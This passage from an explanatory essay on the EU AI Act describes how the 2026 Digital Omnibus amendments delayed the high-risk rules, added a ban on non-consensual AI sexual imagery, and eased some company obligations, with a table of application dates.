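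Capacci and colleagues feared that quantitative limits would slow the technology down. Developers may still train models of any size, but the threshold adds duties for models that cross it. The objection therefore holds only if those duties are expensive compared with training the model. That seems unlikely for models of this size, which cost tens of millions of euros or more to train.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

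On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the Act's high-risk rules. Euronews (2025) reported that software for analysing CVs, marking exams or assessing loan applications would have until December 2027 to comply. Parliament and the Council agreed, and the amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that legislators separated the AI changes from the rest of the Digital Omnibus to meet that deadline.

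The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the unexpectedly heavy burden of compliance to delays in technical standards and in national authorities' preparations. This supports the warning by Capacci and colleagues that much would depend on rules and authorities that did not yet exist. The legislators left the substance of most duties unchanged, and the preamble's explanation is not an admission that the duties themselves are too strict.

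By 5 December 2026, the position was as follows.

| Duty | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Original bans, such as social scoring | Since 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025; models already on the market then have until 2 August 2027 |
| Telling users about chatbots and deepfakes | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | Since 2 August 2026 for new systems and 2 December 2026 for older ones |
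| Ban on AI-made sexual images of real people without consent, and of child abuse | Since 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems on the list of sensitive areas | From 2 December 2027, delayed from 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products | From 2 August 2028, delayed from 2 August 2027 |

The AI Office's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models also took effect on 2 August 2026, as the law firm Cooley notes in *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cooley lists August 2030 as a new deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, but the 2024 Act already contained that date for systems on the market before the high-risk rules applied.

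The newest ban is stricter than anything critics of European regulation had asked for. It covers "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes. It also covers general image generators if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and the provider has not taken adequate precautions. Jarovsky (2026) says in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the maximum fine is the same as for the older bans.

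Other parts of the amendments reduce companies' obligations. Companies must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. The definition of a safety component now excludes AI that only assists users or improves performance, provided that a failure would not endanger anyone. Machinery moves largely to its own safety law, so manufacturers do not have to comply with two sets of rules. Firms slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized get some of the same relief as smaller ones.

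The Commission proposed that companies should no longer have to register a system they judge to fall outside the high-risk category. Parliament and the Council kept the requirement but simplified the procedure. The maker of the CV-formatting software must therefore still record its judgement where an authority can check it.

The delay has a drawback as well as a benefit for small firms. Member states now have until 2 August 2027, a year later than planned, to open the sandboxes that Capacci and colleagues thought small firms would need. A start-up with a recruitment product could have only four months to use one before the high-risk rules apply. Under the original timetable it could have had none, because both deadlines fell on the same day.

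Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the Commission's proposed changes to the GDPR and other data laws when the AI amendments entered into force, according to White & Case. If data restrictions are what hold European companies back, those negotiations matter more for competitiveness than the new dates in the AI Act.
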